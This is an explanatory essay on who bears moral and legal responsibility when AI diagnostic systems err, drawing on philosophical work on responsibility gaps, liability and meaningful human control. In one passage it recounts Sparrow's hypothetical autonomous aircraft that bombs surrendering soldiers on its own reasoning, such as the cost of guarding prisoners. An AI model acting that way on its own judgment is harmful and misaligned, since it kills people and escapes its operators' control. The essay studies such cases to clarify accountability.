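# Moral and legal responsibility for AI decisions: who answers for an error in medical diagnosis

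## What responsibility means when an AI system helps to make a diagnosis

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to look for tumours on scans, sort urgent cases from routine ones and suggest diagnoses to doctors. These systems make mistakes, as doctors do, and some of the mistakes injure patients. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for about twenty years over who answers for such an injury. The question is difficult partly because "responsibility" covers blame, the duty to explain and the duty to pay, which can fall on different people.

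An ordinary error might begin when a man of sixty has a chest CT scan and an AI system that searches for lung nodules (small growths, a few of which are early cancers) marks nothing. The radiologist reports the scan as clear. A year later, the man has advanced cancer that began in a nodule visible on the first scan. The radiologist signed the report, but many other people contributed to the error.

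Some of the people involved in an AI diagnosis worked on the data. Developers build such systems by machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit thousands of example scans that doctors have labelled. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) describes how the labels for lung nodules go wrong. A biopsy is the definitive test, but not every patient has one, so experienced doctors label the images by eye. They differ in judgement, work with images from different scanners and follow different labelling standards. If they missed faint nodules, the system will probably miss them too.

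The developer chose the training data and wrote the software, and may have made a coding error. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* lists such errors as a source of harm, alongside poor training data and misuse. A regulator allowed the product onto the market. The hospital bought it, perhaps without testing it on its own patients, although Zhang and Zhang report that systems built on data from leading hospitals often show bias in community clinics. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, a legal analysis prompted by the spread of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models through Chinese hospitals, treats insufficient evaluation before use as a fault of the hospital itself.

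It can be very hard to work out afterwards which of these people went wrong. *Diffused responsibility* lists the questions an investigator would face (was the fault in the data, the learning process, the software or the user?) and concludes that even the designers will struggle to answer them. The same problem existed long before AI in bureaucracies and corporations, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to blame any one of them (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021, *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*). Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

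### Cause, role, answerability, culpability, liability

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from a list of senses of "responsible" that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew up in the 1960s. The least demanding is causal responsibility. Under the paper's test, someone is a cause of a harm if their conduct was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient to produce it. A doctor who mislabelled training scans years ago in another country can be a cause of a missed cancer in this sense, and so can a faulty scanner, but this does not establish that anyone is to blame. Official guidance in England has advised people who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers take it as an accusation. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overdone, provided everyone remembers that causing a harm is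 only one of the requirements for blame.

Responsibility can also mean the duties that come with a job. The radiologist has to look at the scan, and the hospital has to check that the software works with its machines. Porter and colleagues say such duties should be clearly stated, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. If a radiologist's managers tell her to double-check every AI result and also to get through twice as many scans, her role fails to meet at least the last two criteria.

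A person is answerable for a decision when others can rightly ask her to give reasons for it. When the patient asks the radiologist why she reported his scan as clear, he may simply want to understand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci compare such questions with everyday ones, like why a friend was late or turned down a job, and distinguish them from blame. In their medical example, a doctor relies on an AI system whose workings nobody can explain to her. She then cannot explain her diagnosis to the patient, which is a problem even when the diagnosis is correct.

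A person is culpable if they deserve blame for a wrong. Porter and colleagues argue that this requires both answerability and a failure to meet either a moral duty or the care and respect people generally owe one another. A radiologist who signed the report without opening the images is culpable, but one who looked carefully and missed a nodule that most of her colleagues would also have missed is probably not.

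Liability, finally, is a legal duty to compensate, and someone can be liable without being to blame. If the careless radiologist is an employee, her hospital may have to pay for her negligence (her failure to take the care the law requires) even though its managers did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can bear this kind of responsibility without having contributed to the harm. Under strict liability, a manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product even if no one proves fault.

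Writers in this field use terms inconsistently, especially "accountability". Porter and colleagues use it to mean deserving blame, whereas Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" to mean the duty to explain oneself. An author who complains that nobody is accountable for a diagnosis may mean either.

### When blame is fair

Most philosophers hold that a person deserves blame only if she meets two conditions. The control condition limits her responsibility to what she could sufficiently influence, and the knowledge condition limits it to what she knew or should have known. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, add that a lack of control or knowledge excuses her only if it is not her own fault. A doctor who is drunk on duty may be unable to read a scan properly, but that does not excuse her, because she chose to drink.

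Ignorance causes more dispute. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) is a man in a fitness centre who presses what he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which a woman is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. If he had no way of knowing what the button did, he seems blameless. If he ignored a warning sign above it, most philosophers would say that his ignorance does not fully excuse him, and that his blame for the broken arm derives from his earlier failure to read the sign. The equivalent for a radiologist would be throwing away, unread, a notice that the system tends to miss small nodules.

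Some philosophers argue that people are blameworthy for failing to inform themselves only if they knew at the time that this was wrong, or were at fault for not knowing it. The same test then applies to that earlier fault, and so on. On this view, many people who are ordinarily blamed would be excused. Opponents point to cases of forgetting. A babysitter who knew about a child's allergy but forgot it and served the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though she didn't think of the danger at the time. Porter and colleagues side with ordinary judgement and ask what the person could reasonably have foreseen. This seems the only workable standard for medicine, since the profession expects its members to keep themselves informed.

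AI can make both conditions for responsibility harder to meet. Many diagnostic systems are black boxes, meaning that their users cannot follow how they get from input to output. With some kinds of machine learning, the programmers cannot follow it either. A radiologist can know how often such a system is right without knowing why it missed a particular nodule. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, also makes her less likely to overrule the system, though she remains free to do so.

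Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, apply the two traditional conditions for responsibility to a doctor who receives advice from an AI system. She meets both conditions for her final choice to follow the advice or not. But she cannot change the process that produced the advice, and often cannot tell how it worked. They conclude that nobody involved, including developers and safety engineers, robustly meets the conditions for the system's own decisions. This is one version of the claim that AI creates a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible but no person meets the usual conditions.

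### Who decides

The strength of such a claim depends on what the system does in the clinic. When the system is used as a second reader, it examines a scan separately from the radiologist. If their results differ, she looks at the image again or asks a colleague. A doctor makes the decision, and she forms her own view before the system's result can influence her.

In triage, the system moves scans that look urgent to the top of the queue. A doctor still makes every diagnosis, but in practice the software determines how long each patient waits. If it ranks a man's collapsed lung as routine, he may come to harm before any doctor has seen his scan. There is then no medical judgement about him to examine, only the hospital's earlier decision to sort its patients this way.

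The third use is advice. The system offers a diagnosis or a probability, which the doctor considers before deciding. Habli and colleagues illustrate the difficulties of this arrangement with a treatment system, the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London developed for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It analyses 48 features of the patient's electronic record and recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for each four-hour period. In 2020 it was still a proof of concept, and no doctor was following its recommendations. Because the record cannot capture every loss of fluid, the system might recommend more fluid for a patient when any doctor at the bedside could see that the patient already had too much.

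Such cases are the reason for having a doctor decide, but Habli and colleagues see a dilemma in this arrangement. If the doctor forms her own opinion every time, the system adds little. If she accepts its advice blindly, she has less control and less knowledge. The dilemma seems less severe when the system acts as a second reader, since this takes extra time mainly when it and the doctor disagree. It is most severe when the advice arrives first and the doctor is in a hurry.

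An autonomous diagnostic system issues a diagnosis without a doctor reviewing that case, so people make all their decisions earlier, when they design, approve and install the system. *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, an article on the use of AI in British heart medicine, reports that the Canadian Association of Radiologists ties liability to the degree of autonomy. Liability for a misdiagnosis would rest with the clinician while a system only assists, and should shift towards the manufacturer as autonomy grows. For liability to shift, the clinician would have to prove that she used the product exactly as intended, which is a considerable burden.

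### Whether the system itself could answer for the error

Most authors rule out holding the AI system itself responsible. Porter and colleagues argue that it is not a voluntary actor because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Other writers point to its lack of consciousness or understanding, and Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, reserve moral agency for human beings because AI systems lack autonomy and sentience. Most of the medical literature also places responsibility with humans. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, on AI in gastroenterology, leaves ultimate responsibility for patients with health professionals and their institutions. *Beyond the algorithm*, which reviews work on radiology and cancer care, finds strong agreement with this view. It also objects to calling an AI system an "assistant" or an "ally", since the words hint at a moral status it does not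 have.

The arguments from consciousness rest on contested philosophy. Porter and colleagues make a more practical argument that does not, which is that a company could easily avoid responsibility by blaming the algorithm. They also warn against the opposite mistake. Once the machine is ruled out as a responsible party, blame and legal claims tend to fall on the nearest human, who is often the easiest to sue. They borrow the term "liability sink" for a clinician in that position. The radiologist in the lung case could become one, even if the fault lay in labels she never saw.

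A minority has wanted to leave open the possibility of holding the machine itself responsible. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution addressed to the European Commission, raised the possibility of making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" who would have to make good any damage they cause. The idea was more tentative than people who cite it often suggest. It was an option for "the long run", listed last of six that Parliament wanted the Commission to study, after compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The same resolution states that for now responsibility must lie with a human, and that in robotic surgery the final decision must remain with a human surgeon. The proposal also concerned compensation, and an electronic person would need money or insurance before a patient could collect anything, so somebody would still have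 to provide the funds. According to Porter and colleagues, no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons.

A more philosophical case for holding AI systems themselves responsible compares them to companies. Courts already treat a corporation as a legal person, and the lawyer Gabriel Hallevy, whom *Corporate Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes, thinks it unreasonable to deny AI systems what criminal law grants to an abstract entity. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List supports the comparison by defining an agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. Firms, states and some AI systems meet this definition. List cites the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987 with the loss of almost two hundred lives. An inquiry found sloppiness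 throughout the company, but the law held nobody responsible in proportion to the disaster because it looked only at individuals. List argues that this shortfall might not have arisen if the company itself could have been blamed.

For List, an entity can be responsible only if it can judge right and wrong and respond properly to those judgements, has access to the relevant information, and has control over its choices. The convenience of having someone to blame does not make a machine responsible, just as a hurricane is not responsible for the damage it does. Some companies meet these conditions, with their ethics committees and compliance departments. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet them, but accepts that existing ones do not yet. A chatbot would not meet them merely by giving fluent reasons for a diagnosis, because those reasons would also have to affect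 what it does.

In his notes, List discusses a difference between companies and AI systems. A company can respond to moral criticism at least partly because it consists of people who can. An AI system has no human members, so engineers would have to build this capacity into it. List thinks that is possible in principle, though he concedes that it is difficult.

List would therefore allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or else their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral machines is too onerous, given the technical obstacles and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also questions whether agreements to transfer liability can fill a gap unless there are already independent grounds for holding a group responsible. Where neither the systems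 nor their representatives can realistically meet his condition, List falls back on strict liability for owners or operators. The man with lung cancer could then claim compensation without a court having to decide what sort of agent had missed his nodule.

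## Matthias's learning machine and the first responsibility gap argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from a short 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, *The responsibility gap*. Matthias, who worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel, starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. The operator answers for the results if a machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers for them if it doesn't. The operating manual marks the boundary between the two, and it gives the operator control by listing what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual of this kind. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes.

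Sometimes nobody is at fault, as in Matthias's example of a technician on Earth who is steering a vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, when the vehicle falls into a hole. Society treats the loss as an accident and spreads the cost through taxes or insurance. Matthias then changes the example so that the vehicle steers itself. After each stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the terrain and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole again. This time the operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the machine acted on data it gathered on Mars. Matthias tells similar stories about a lift that learns traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and about a robot dog that teaches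 itself to gallop and injures a child.

Matthias's medical example is software by Z. H. Zhou and colleagues that learns to identify lung cancer cells in microscope images of needle biopsies. He describes it as a tool for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Its makers designed it to miss cancers very rarely, but took much less precaution against false alarms. A false alarm is not immediately life-threatening, but it can cost a healthy person money and cause great distress. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm, because the programmer did the best he could, if everyone knew the software's limitations beforehand. In a note he adds that society as a whole has chosen a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks.

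Matthias closes with five steps. Together with his opening principle about control, they give the following argument:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. Programmers used to write every line of code. Now that they train neural networks and let programs evolve, they no longer know exactly what their products contain and cannot check them for errors.
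3. A learning machine's behaviour depends more and more on its surroundings and less on a fixed program.
4. A machine that has to cope with changing conditions must go on learning while it is in use, so it will make mistakes while it is in use.
5. In a growing number of situations, no human expert can supervise the machine, either in principle or because supervision would cost too much.
6. Therefore, there is a growing class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to be responsible. This is the responsibility gap.
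7. Society cannot do without such machines, because simple programs that people can verify are unable to handle tasks like traffic control or automated medical diagnosis.
8. Therefore, society must find a way to deal with the gap in its moral practice and its laws.

Matthias argues that society must either give up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

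### Sparrow on the programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, goes through the candidates for responsibility more systematically. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned. It fully understands the situation and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too expensive. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes.

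The programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the people who deployed it accepted that risk. More importantly for Sparrow, an autonomous system learns from experience and can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

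Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but an autonomous weapon is meant to choose its own targets. The officer's orders influence that choice without determining it, and Sparrow thinks that as autonomy increases, blaming her must at some point become unfair.

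Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. The machine would have to suffer in such a way that, if it turned out to be innocent, we would feel we had seriously wronged it. Friction in a robot's gears would not meet that standard. A machine that did meet it would be a moral person, and there would be little point in sending it to war to spare human soldiers.

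The weapon is then like a child soldier, who acts too independently for adults to control but understands too little to be responsible. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it. He therefore concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, though Matthias had thought that refusing the technology was hardly an option.

Much of this does not apply to a program that looks for lung nodules. Sparrow's weapon has states that work like beliefs, desires and values, and it can revise them. He says that a simpler machine plays only a causal role in an outcome, and that if anyone is responsible, it is the person who put the machine in that position. By that standard, the hospital or the developer could still be responsible. His premise about just war also has no obvious medical equivalent, because a patient, unlike an enemy soldier, usually hopes to gain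 from the risk he runs.

Two of Matthias's points do apply to medical diagnosis. The first is that bereaved relatives are entitled to know who made a decision and why, which is the demand for answerability. The second concerns fighter pilots whose computers label other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but if the label was wrong, it is unclear how far he is responsible for firing. A radiologist who sees the software's result before she reads the scan is in much the same position.

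### How much a person has to foresee

Matthias is right that neural networks are black boxes. Older expert systems, including some for medical diagnosis, stored their knowledge as explicit rules that a programmer could inspect and correct. With a neural network, people can only try test cases and look at the output. But Matthias notes that we are in the same position with other people, which is why we have examinations. A hospital cannot look inside a new radiologist's head, so it hires her on her exam results and references. The important difference is that the radiologist, unlike the software, can answer for her mistakes.

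Matthias's point about learning during use applies well to the lift. If a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, the system has to try new patterns and will sometimes be wrong, and last month's tests may no longer describe it. The point applies less well to the cancer software, because he never says that the software keeps learning after installation. If it doesn't, its makers can measure its error rate before any clinic uses it. If a hospital did install a system that experimented with diagnoses on real patients, somebody would have decided to allow that. Matthias himself writes that the creator of such a system must "explicitly permit" its errors, which suggests that the creator has some control over them.

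One remedy would be for a doctor to check every result. Matthias dismisses this in a note because the software was meant for places with no expert, and if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. That may be true of the rural clinic, but ordinary radiology departments have experts and still use such software as a second reader. The same objection applies to the claim that society cannot do without learning machines. Where there is no pathologist, the alternative to the software may be no diagnosis at all, but a hospital with enough radiologists can decline to buy it.

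The control premise is the most important, and it depends on what a person must be able to predict. Matthias argues that a manufacturer's statistical predictions about a learning machine would not help settle who is responsible, because they would not guarantee against errors. Errors would still be possible, for example, even if 97% of lifts ran within 1% of their best performance.

However, people do not normally have to foresee the exact harm to be blamed for it. A driver who speeds past a school cannot predict which child will step into the road, but nobody thinks this excuses her. It is enough that she knew, or should have known, what kind of harm might follow. The makers of the cancer software knew that it would raise false alarms, because they chose a design that favoured false alarms over missed cancers. They can explain that choice and are answerable for it, but whether they are culpable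 depends on whether the risk was reasonable. If it was, and everyone who used the software knew its limitations, then perhaps nobody deserves blame when a healthy villager receives a diagnosis of cancer.

Knowing that errors will occur is enough for answerability, and sometimes for blame, but it does not guarantee that someone is to blame for each particular error. Matthias partly acknowledges this when he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without proper warnings, but he sets the matter aside as "a different point". That point is probably the most important one for a patient who wants someone to answer for a misdiagnosis. A harder case arises when the developer measured the error rate on patients unlike those in the clinic. The question then is whether she should have known that her figures might not hold there.

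The argument proves less about the law than Matthias claims. He discusses moral and legal responsibility together and concludes that manufacturers can be neither morally responsible nor liable. But strict liability does not depend on fault, so a manufacturer's lack of control does not rule it out.

### Attempts to deny or shrink the gap

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, dispute Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. They accept that some killings fall into a responsibility gap. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen this, no one was fully responsible. Child soldiers are different because adults armed them. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army, cannot excuse himself by pointing to the immaturity of the children he sent to kill. Similarly, someone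 who lets a learner drive alone is negligent because she can't yet drive properly. By this reasoning, a hospital would be responsible for the mistakes of software that it should have known was not good enough.

That leaves software that is good enough but still makes mistakes. For this case, Simpson and Müller borrow from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, meaning how reliable a system has to be, given its cost, its value and who bears the risk. If a seven-ton lorry brings down a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is responsible, and if the bridge falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is. But if it falls in a once-in-300-years flood, perhaps nobody is responsible, because the extra money needed to make it strong enough was better spent elsewhere.

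Drugs are more complicated, since regulators cannot tell from one bad reaction whether a drug is reliable enough. Suppose the standard for the malaria drug Mefloquine is that at most one patient in 1,000 suffers hallucinations. To find out whether the drug meets this standard, regulators need figures for everyone who takes it. Simpson and Müller say that the company is not to blame for the hallucinations it knew would occur, but remains responsible for them because it sells a product that it knows can do serious harm. They call this a "blameworthiness gap".

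A nodule detector is more like the drug than the bridge. A single missed nodule proves little about it, but the company that sells it can still be answerable and liable for the miss. This seems to me roughly what is left of Matthias's argument once we drop the requirement that someone predict the particular error.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to how Simpson and Müller would set the tolerance level. If failures must be as rare as is technologically feasible, engineers will tend to decide what that means, and they may honestly believe they did everything that could be expected when the public would disagree. Courts have met this problem in medical negligence cases, and have tended to move away from relying on professional opinion alone. Simpson and Müller do give public authorities the job of testing and licensing, but nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care in building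 a diagnostic AI system. Until someone does, it will often be unclear whether a given error was tolerable.

Johannes Himmelreich defends the commander's responsibility more directly. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, he argues that a commander who has no control over a particular harm still controls the risk of it, which is enough to hold her responsible. A hospital manager who installs a triage system controls a risk in the same sense. The best reply is that this control makes her responsible for running the risk but leaves open whether she is responsible for the injury. She also needs to know roughly how large the risk is, which she may not if the manufacturer's figures come from other hospitals.

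In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke responds to Sparrow by distributing responsibility across the whole military chain of command. Hospitals also have hierarchies, but the company that trained the software is not part of them.

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap because he thinks responsibility takes several forms and our practices are flexible. People can ask for reasons, demand compensation or insist on improvements, and he thinks they can even hold an AI system to account by correcting its behaviour. He is right that people can still respond to an error when nobody is to blame. But correcting a program does little to answer a patient who asks why nobody told him about his tumour. A person has to answer him, and Matthias asked whether anyone is suitable to do so.

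Peter Königs grants that gaps may occur but doubts that they matter much. Champagne (2025) disagrees in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*. Champagne and Tonkens had earlier suggested, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, that someone of high standing could fill the gap by accepting "blank check" responsibility for what military robots do.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give practical reasons to worry. People who can expect to escape blame have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to be compensated, and people who want somebody to blame may choose a scapegoat. Insurance could compensate victims but would do less to prevent carelessness, so Königs's optimism is easier to accept where regulators closely monitor developers and hospitals.

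### Many hands without a learning machine

The problem of many hands can leave no one to blame for a harm even when no learning machine is involved. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people bear under the leading theories, individually or together, and how much we firmly intuit that somebody should bear. The definition fits these cases well because the individual shares of responsibility can add up to less than the harm seems to warrant.

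Suppose a hospital uses no AI and a patient's scan report never reaches his doctor. A secretary typed an old address, a manager had cut the staff who would have noticed, the radiologist assumed someone would telephone, and the doctor was on leave. Each lapse is minor and has an excuse, and each person could reasonably expect the others to catch the mistake. The patient dies of a treatable cancer. An inquiry could establish every fact and still find nobody who deserves blame in proportion to the death.

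AI increases the number of people and organizations that contribute to an outcome. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a partly automated car. One company makes the car, another supplies its digital systems, and a third supplies the machine learning, using data from thousands of other drivers. Separate agencies set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Diagnostic software has a similar list of contributors, and machine learning makes it harder to distinguish their shares.

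Better testing may help when nobody could have foreseen the error, but it will not help much when everyone left the checking to someone else. In that case, the hospital has to decide who checks what. Matthias overlooks this kind of failure because he treats the loss of control as a consequence of programming techniques.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that there are at least four gaps, with different causes.

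A culpability gap, the kind Matthias and Sparrow had in mind, exists when something has gone wrong and nobody deserves the blame. It arises when many people are involved and the system is unpredictable or opaque, so that each person has a legitimate excuse. For example, an automated car might be in a crash that was avoidable in principle, though no individual could have predicted or prevented it.

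Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call answerability "moral accountability", and a gap in it affects people who cannot explain their own decisions. The doctor in their medical example cannot explain hers because her system is a black box. Commercial secrecy can have the same effect, because companies often hide the workings of software that their own engineers understand. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that the doctor may eventually become unwilling, as well as unable, to discuss her part in the decision.

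Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to citizens, for instance before a parliament or a court. Computer systems weaken it by moving discretion from the official who deals with a case to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. In some American states, contractors who ran welfare systems could not or would not explain mistakes in allocating benefits. A public hospital that buys its triage software from a company could face the same problem if patients ask why some waited longer than others.

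Active responsibility is people's forward-looking duty to prevent harm and do good. The gap appears when they do not recognise this duty or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their harmful side effects are none of her business. They also describe soldiers who know the law of war but break it with a new AI weapon because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from superiors. In medicine, the equivalent might be an engineer who works only on the accuracy of a nodule detector and never asks how tired radiologists will use it.

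The classification is helpful, but the four are not gaps in quite the same sense. The doctor may be unable to explain a correct diagnosis, in which case there is no harm to answer for. The complacent manager neglects a duty and may well be culpable if a patient suffers as a result, so there is a responsible person. Failures of active responsibility are perhaps better understood as a cause of the other gaps.

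### Meaningful human control

To address all four responsibility gaps together, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Their version, which Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018, applies to the machine together with the people and organisation around it, and has two conditions.

The tracking condition requires the people and the machine, taken together, to respond to the relevant people's relevant reasons and to the relevant facts. Nobody has to program moral values into the machine, because the people can do the responding. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system to know enough about what it can and cannot do. She must also know that others may rightly hold her responsible for its behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role.

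Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply these ideas to a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian. The legal process focused on the operator in the car, who could have intervened. But the car was on the road because Uber wanted to test unfinished technology there and the state's authorities wanted to attract technology companies. The arrangement tracked their reasons too, so Uber and the authorities both bear some moral responsibility and owe the victim's family and the public an explanation.

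For a nodule detector, tracking begins with a list of whose reasons should count. The patient wants doctors to find a cancer early and to spare him a needless biopsy. The radiologist wants alerts that she has time to examine. The hospital wants short waiting lists, and the manufacturer wants sales. If the manufacturer reduces the number of alerts so that scans take less time, and small tumours therefore go unmarked, the arrangement puts the hospital's reasons ahead of the patient's. Tracking also fails if the hospital installs a new scanner, the software performs worse on the new images and nobody notices. A weekly check of results by a radiologist could restore tracking without changing the software.

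Tracing responsibility means looking for one person who has both the knowledge and the moral capacity. The developer's engineers may know that the system misses faint nodules but have no contact with patients. The radiologist accepts responsibility for her patients but may know only the overall accuracy from the sales brochure. Neither meets both requirements alone, although together they do. The hospital could fix this by giving the radiologist the error rates for different kinds of nodule, training her on the system's typical mistakes and leaving her time to look for them. In Matthias's rural clinic, the person running the software may have no training in pathology, so someone else would have to be responsible, perhaps a doctor at a regional hospital who decides where the software is used.

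Tracing therefore offers some protection against scapegoating, since putting someone's name on a form is not enough to make them responsible. Making the software explainable might help her, although Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider it neither necessary nor sufficient. The main weakness of their approach is vagueness. They criticise Simpson and Müller for assuming a fair standard of care that nobody has yet worked out, but their own terms, "sufficient" knowledge and "relevant" reasons, also need a good deal of clarification. They present the approach as a sketch for further research. It is more useful to a hospital deciding how to introduce a system than to a court deciding who was at fault for a past error.

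### Being responsible and holding responsible

Some of the disagreement about gaps comes from an older dispute about responsibility itself. Before 1962, philosophers commonly assumed that a person is responsible because she has certain capacities, such as control, and that this makes it right to hold her responsible. Peter Strawson reversed the order that year, arguing that our practices of resentment, gratitude and blame determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon argue that writers on AI have taken sides in this dispute, often without saying so.

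If being responsible comes first, a gap is easy to describe. The man with the missed tumour is angry and wants someone to blame, but nobody involved had the necessary control and knowledge, so his anger has no proper target. Sparrow and Himmelreich both reason this way and disagree only about whether the commander has enough control.

If our practices of holding people responsible come first, a gap is much harder to describe. If patients, doctors and courts all came to hold hospitals responsible for the errors of their software, no further fact about control could show them to be wrong. Tigard's position is roughly that new technology might unsettle our practices for a time, but people would adapt them. Oimann and Tollon found no author who puts our practices first and also believes in a gap. Da Silva's definition helps to explain why. It compares what theories of responsibility imply with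 what our intuitions require, and the two can hardly differ if the theory is built on our reactions.

An obvious objection to putting practices first is that a whole society can be wrong. If most people began to blame small children as they blame adults, the children would not become responsible. Defenders usually reply that a reaction counts only if it is fitting, meaning that there is the right kind of reason for it. But this seems to bring back the responsibility gap. Anger does not seem fitting towards a radiologist who looked carefully and could not have known that the software was faulty, apparently because she lacked knowledge and control. A follower of Strawson would say that these conditions matter only because our practices make them matter. Even so, unless those practices change, a misdiagnosis can still leave no one whom it is fitting to blame.

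## The radiologist who trusted the machine and was wrong

Lang and colleagues build their account of the responsibility gap around a misdiagnosis that seems to leave nobody to blame. A radiologist studies a patient's X-ray and medical history and thinks a tumour may be malignant. An AI system that is more accurate and less biased than he is classifies it as benign with high confidence. He may have disagreed with the system several times before and turned out to be wrong. He therefore accepts its result and does not recommend a biopsy, though without the system he would have stood by his own opinion. The tumour is malignant, the delay lets the cancer progress, and the patient dies.

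Unlike the radiologist who missed a lung nodule, this one reached the correct diagnosis but then deferred to the system. A grieving family would find that hard to forgive. But he did so because its record made it seem more likely to be right than he was, and people generally want doctors to take such evidence seriously. Lang and colleagues set the law aside and ask whether anyone deserves moral blame.

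### Who had enough control and knowledge

Habli and colleagues' conclusion about doctors who take advice from an AI system applies to the radiologist. He meets the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility for his choice to defer, since he could have recommended a biopsy or consulted a colleague, but he does not meet them for the system's error. Lang and colleagues think the choice he is responsible for was correct, because they believe the moral case for deferring grows stronger the more a system outperforms doctors.

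The hospital's managers bought the system and could have made rules for when a doctor and the software disagreed, such as sending the scan to a second radiologist. If they never considered such disagreements, they may well be at fault. The case is harder if they tested the system on their own patients, found that it reduced errors and trained the staff to use it. They would then have known that it would fail some patients, but not which ones.

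The developer is in a similar position. Lang and colleagues give the example of Google's breast-screening software. Its developers trained it on 91,000 mammograms from women in Britain and the United States whose diagnoses they already knew, and compared its false alarms and missed cancers with those of radiologists. A developer who reported such figures honestly and fixed every known fault seems blameless for the next missed cancer.

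### Two ways of denying the gap

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap here because nobody broke a norm. One such norm is a limit on errors, like Simpson and Müller's tolerance level. A factory's customer may agree to accept batches with up to 2.5% defective widgets, and the developer of a diagnostic system that is right 97.5% of the time could appeal to a similar limit. The radiologist could appeal to the standard of care (what a reasonably competent doctor would have done). If the hospital had tested the system properly and the profession had accepted it, he did nothing wrong by relying on it. The philosopher Alex London points out that medicine was opaque long before AI. Doctors often cannot put into words the overall impression behind a diagnosis, and they prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work.

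Lang and colleagues reply that this begs the question by assuming that whatever the profession accepts is morally good enough. That is a fair reply to a hospital that thinks professional custom settles the matter. But if the standard is a good one, and patients who understood the alternatives would accept it, it is hard to see what wrong anyone has done or why anyone should be blamed. The argument from norms therefore seems to succeed on blame, but it does less to answer the family's other claims. At 97.5% accuracy, 25 patients in every 1,000 receive a wrong diagnosis, and they cannot return it the way a factory's customer can return faulty widgets. Each of them can reasonably ask what happened, even if everyone followed the rules.

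The other way to deny the gap is to trace responsibility back to a person. Ezio Di Nucci holds that it lies with whoever chose to delegate the task to the machine. Suppose a hospital's doctors use an AI system to run a lottery for scarce treatment, weighted to make the result fairer. They are as responsible for the outcome as if they had thrown darts at a board weighted the same way. By this reasoning, the radiologist answers for the missed cancer because he chose to use the system and to accept its result. Other writers hold him responsible because, as the human supervisor, he had the job of catching mistakes.

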